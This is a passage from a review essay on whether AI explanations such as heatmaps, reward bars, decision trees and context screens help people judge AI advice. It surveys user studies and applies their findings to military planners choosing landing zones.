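Another study, *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (2021), found that attention maps did not help people predict whether a model would answer questions about pictures correctly. The maps showed which parts of a picture the model attended to. People were right 56.87% of the time with the map and 57.18% without it. They expected a correct answer when the bright areas covered the relevant part of the picture, but a model can attend to the right object and still get the answer wrong.

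The landing-zone heatmap could mislead a planner in the same way, because its bright areas match her expectations no matter how old the patrol report is. Alqaraawi and colleagues conclude that researchers should look beyond instance-level explanations to help people anticipate a model's output.

### The average effect

Müller summarises two earlier reviews of whether explanations improve performance in general. Schemmer and colleagues (2022) found that, on average, people did better with explained AI advice than with no AI, but no better than with the same advice unexplained. Fok and Weld (2023) also found no general benefit from explanations.

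Both reviews combine many kinds of explanation, data and task, and each includes only two or three studies of image classification. They are a reason to doubt a vendor who claims that explanations improve decisions in general, but they are weak evidence about a particular heatmap in a particular job. An average near zero could also hide gains in some tasks and losses in others, and the heatmap studies found both.

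In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) compared explanations with other kinds of support. Their 108 participants answered 20 questions about planning meals for people with diabetes, first alone, then with an AI suggestion, and then with one of six additions. When the suggestion was wrong, participants abandoned 94 of their 203 correct first answers, or 46%. The 18 people who also saw a picture of the AI's attention later rated the system as more reliable. It is unclear whether their decisions improved, because the paper reports two contradictory results for their accuracy (p = .018 and p = .673). Showing the AI's confidence did improve accuracy (p = .004).

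### Explaining an agent's moves

Researchers have compared heatmaps with explanations of expected reward for agents that make a sequence of decisions. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues describe one such experiment, part of a DARPA-funded line of work, in *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*. The 124 participants, who had no training in AI, watched an agent control a tank in a simple strategy game and choose which of four areas to attack. One group saw heatmaps of the agent's attention, another saw bars showing the types of reward it expected from its choices, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

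At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's choice, then saw what it did and any explanation their group received. At the end of the two-hour session, they described in writing how the agent made decisions. Only the group with both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than the group with none. The reward bars helped participants predict the agent's choices more than the heatmaps did, but results varied widely from one decision to the next, and no group showed signs of improving during the session.

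It makes sense that combining the two helped, because they answer different questions. A heatmap might show that a convoy-planning agent responded to a bridge, while reward bars could show whether it predicted that the bridge would save time or avoid losses. Even with both, participants had to work out how the agent behaved from individual cases, and the team came to believe that people also needed a method for doing this. In a later experiment where everyone had the same explanations, participants who followed the after-action review for AI reported an average of 13.2 problems, compared with 6.3 for the others. They also found more of the agent's ten known reasoning flaws, and a larger share of the problems they reported were real.

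Those participants only had to watch and judge. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) studied people who also had to do their own work. Under a US Air Force contract, the researchers built an agent that gathers materials in Minecraft while a human player builds a house. The agent chose its actions using small decision trees, each two levels deep with four possible answers. The researchers had written the trees themselves, so the display showed the agent's actual rules rather than a surrogate's approximation.

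In the first of two experiments, 48 people watched recorded play that paused every two minutes for questions. In random order, they watched with no explanation, with a short phrase giving the agent's current status, and with the full tree. Both explanations helped them understand the agent's current decisions, but only the tree helped them predict what it would do next.

In the second experiment, 30 people built the house with the agent as quickly as they could. All had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours, but their times for building the house alone fell into two distinct groups. The researchers called the 17 faster builders experts and the 13 slower ones novices. The novices finished sooner with the status phrase than with no explanation or with the tree, and the tree gave them no significant benefit. The experts took longer with explanations, and longer still when the display showed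 how the agent inferred the player's actions as well as how it chose its own.

An explanation can therefore improve understanding and still slow the work. The tree helped people predict the agent when watching was their only task, but during the game they had to look away from the house to read it. Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts could already anticipate a cooperative agent well enough that reading about it hindered them more than it helped. Participants still rated the agent with the tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than an identically programmed agent with no explanation.

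The split between experts and novices is less certain than the other results. The researchers made it after seeing the solo building times, and with 13 people in the smaller group, a few could have strongly influenced the results. Both groups also had only a 30-second video and a written tutorial to learn each display, so the results may not apply to people who have studied a tree beforehand.

### Showing the situation instead of the reasoning

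People can also judge advice by learning more about the situation, without an explanation of how the AI works. *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) compared this approach with explaining the AI, using a decision much like choosing a landing zone. Each of 180 people recruited online played a spacecraft commander who had to approve or abort a probe's descent to Mars.

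Every participant saw six charts of the planned descent, including its speed and heating, and made a first decision. An AI then gave its verdict, and the participant made a final decision. Some participants also received a sentence explaining the verdict by citing two or three of the charts. Before the charts, others saw three screens of context on position data, the weather and the expected angle of entry. Another group received both, and a control group received neither. The AI was right in 60% of cases, and it failed in specific weather conditions.

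People in the control group made the right final decision about 70% of the time, compared with about 80% in each of the other groups, so context and explanations worked equally well by this measure. Participants who received only the explanation changed their minds to agree with the AI slightly more often, while those who saw context were better at identifying the conditions in which it failed. Srivastava and Feigh conclude that context reduces over-reliance.

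That conclusion is plausible but needs a better test. The measure counts every change towards the AI, including changes that corrected a mistake. The data for the control and context groups came from earlier experiments, so those groups may have differed from the later ones in other ways. The published p-value for the changes is below .0001, but the test statistic reported with it implies about .02. The difference would still be significant, but the evidence for it would be much weaker.

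The context also showed participants the weather, which best predicted the AI's errors. The AI failed in certain weather, so anyone who noticed the pattern could discount its verdict in those conditions. A context screen with irrelevant facts would probably not have helped as much. For the landing zone, the equivalent fact is the age of the patrol report.

### Finding the error and checking it

Fok and Weld suggested that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets the user verify the AI's answer. Their idea can account for many of these results if one separates the effort of finding what to check from the effort of checking it.

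The factory workers with heatmaps overruled 97% of the AI's errors, while the radiologists with heatmaps overruled only 51%. This may be because finding the problem takes most of the effort in inspecting a circuit board. Once a heatmap points to a missing component, a worker can confirm it with a glance at the reference picture. A radiologist directed to a shadow on a chest X-ray must still decide whether it is a lesion. However, the two experiments differed in many other ways, and neither measured how long a check took.

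A commander may have five minutes to judge the landing zone. The heatmap draws her attention to the threat report, but if confirming the launcher's position takes a 15-minute call to another headquarters, she has to decide without that confirmation.

Heatmaps also make false detections easier to check than missed ones. An analyst can use the bright patch to find the rock or shed that a recogniser mistook for a vehicle, but there may be no bright patch to inspect when the recogniser misses a real one. The landing-zone system's most dangerous error is also a miss, in which it reports that a zone is "clear of the threat" when a threat is present.

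The same account can explain why the Minecraft experts did worse with explanations. They could already check what the agent was doing by watching its screen throughout the game, so the tree gave them more to read without saving them much effort.

### Expertise, time and the AI's accuracy

Studies disagree about whether experts or beginners gain more from explanations. Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with untrained people recruited online, whose balanced accuracy rose by 6.3 percentage points with heatmaps, slightly less than the 7.7 points for factory workers. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians benefited most and experienced ones did not benefit significantly.

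Both results are possible because expertise gives people the knowledge to check an explanation but also makes them less likely to need one. Someone who can't tell two similar species of bird apart learns little from a heatmap that highlights a wing. Müller describes an experiment in which heatmaps made laypeople worse at this kind of task when the pictures had been altered to fool the network, probably because the heatmaps made them more likely to agree with it. An explanation is likely to help most when the user could recognise the error but would otherwise overlook it.

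Time pressure probably matters too, but none of these experiments compared a short time limit with a long one. Heatmaps did not slow the factory workers, who spent about five seconds on each board. Explanations slowed the Minecraft experts, who had to read them while building. Participants in the Mars experiment had no time limit, so their results could overstate how well explanations would work in a busy headquarters.

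Kraft and colleagues tested when to show the explanation. Eight sleep specialists marked brief awakenings in overnight recordings, with AI help either from the start or as a check after their own first attempt. The transparent version showed attributions, the AI's confidence, and its decision threshold. When the specialists used it as a later check, their median performance was about 30% better than with unexplained advice. It took more time, though, and most of them preferred having help from the start. With only eight participants and several kinds of information on the same screen, it's unclear from this study how much the attributions contributed.

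The AI's accuracy may also matter. Kraft and colleagues cite a finding by Bansal and colleagues that explanations help only when the AI outperforms people working alone. The Mars experiment is probably an exception, because explanations improved participants' decisions even though the AI was right only 60% of the time, less often than the control group. Participants given explanations could check every verdict against six charts, which may matter more than whether the AI is better than its user.

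### Applying the results in a command post

The factory result applies best to an analyst who spends all day confirming labels on images. Like the Siemens workers, she knows the objects, makes quick decisions and can often see an error once she looks in the right place. But she may not have a reference picture of the same scene, and the enemy has reason to deceive her. A heatmap of a convincing decoy would highlight the decoy. The recogniser may also be right far less often than the factory's AI, which was correct on 97.5% of the boards. The sonar study suggests that expertise and a heatmap may not be enough when the image is hard to interpret.

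A planner with several hours to decide is closer to the Mars participants. She can compare a recommendation with charts, source records and weather before deciding whether to approve it. But the Mars participants could learn the AI's weakness because it failed under conditions shown on the screen, which wouldn't be possible for a planner whose system fails because a fact is missing from its data.

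A commander who has a minute to decide while following a battle is more like the Minecraft players. Those results favour giving her a short status line rather than a tree, as long as the line shows how old the threat report is.

The civilian participants also risked much less than a commander does. A wrong answer in the factory experiment led only to a poor result, and one in Minecraft wasted a few minutes. The radiologists may better show how professionals act when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Without heatmaps, they rejected more than a quarter of the AI's correct advice, mostly by suspecting lesions in healthy lungs. A commander who fears losing a helicopter might reject safe landing zones for the same reason.
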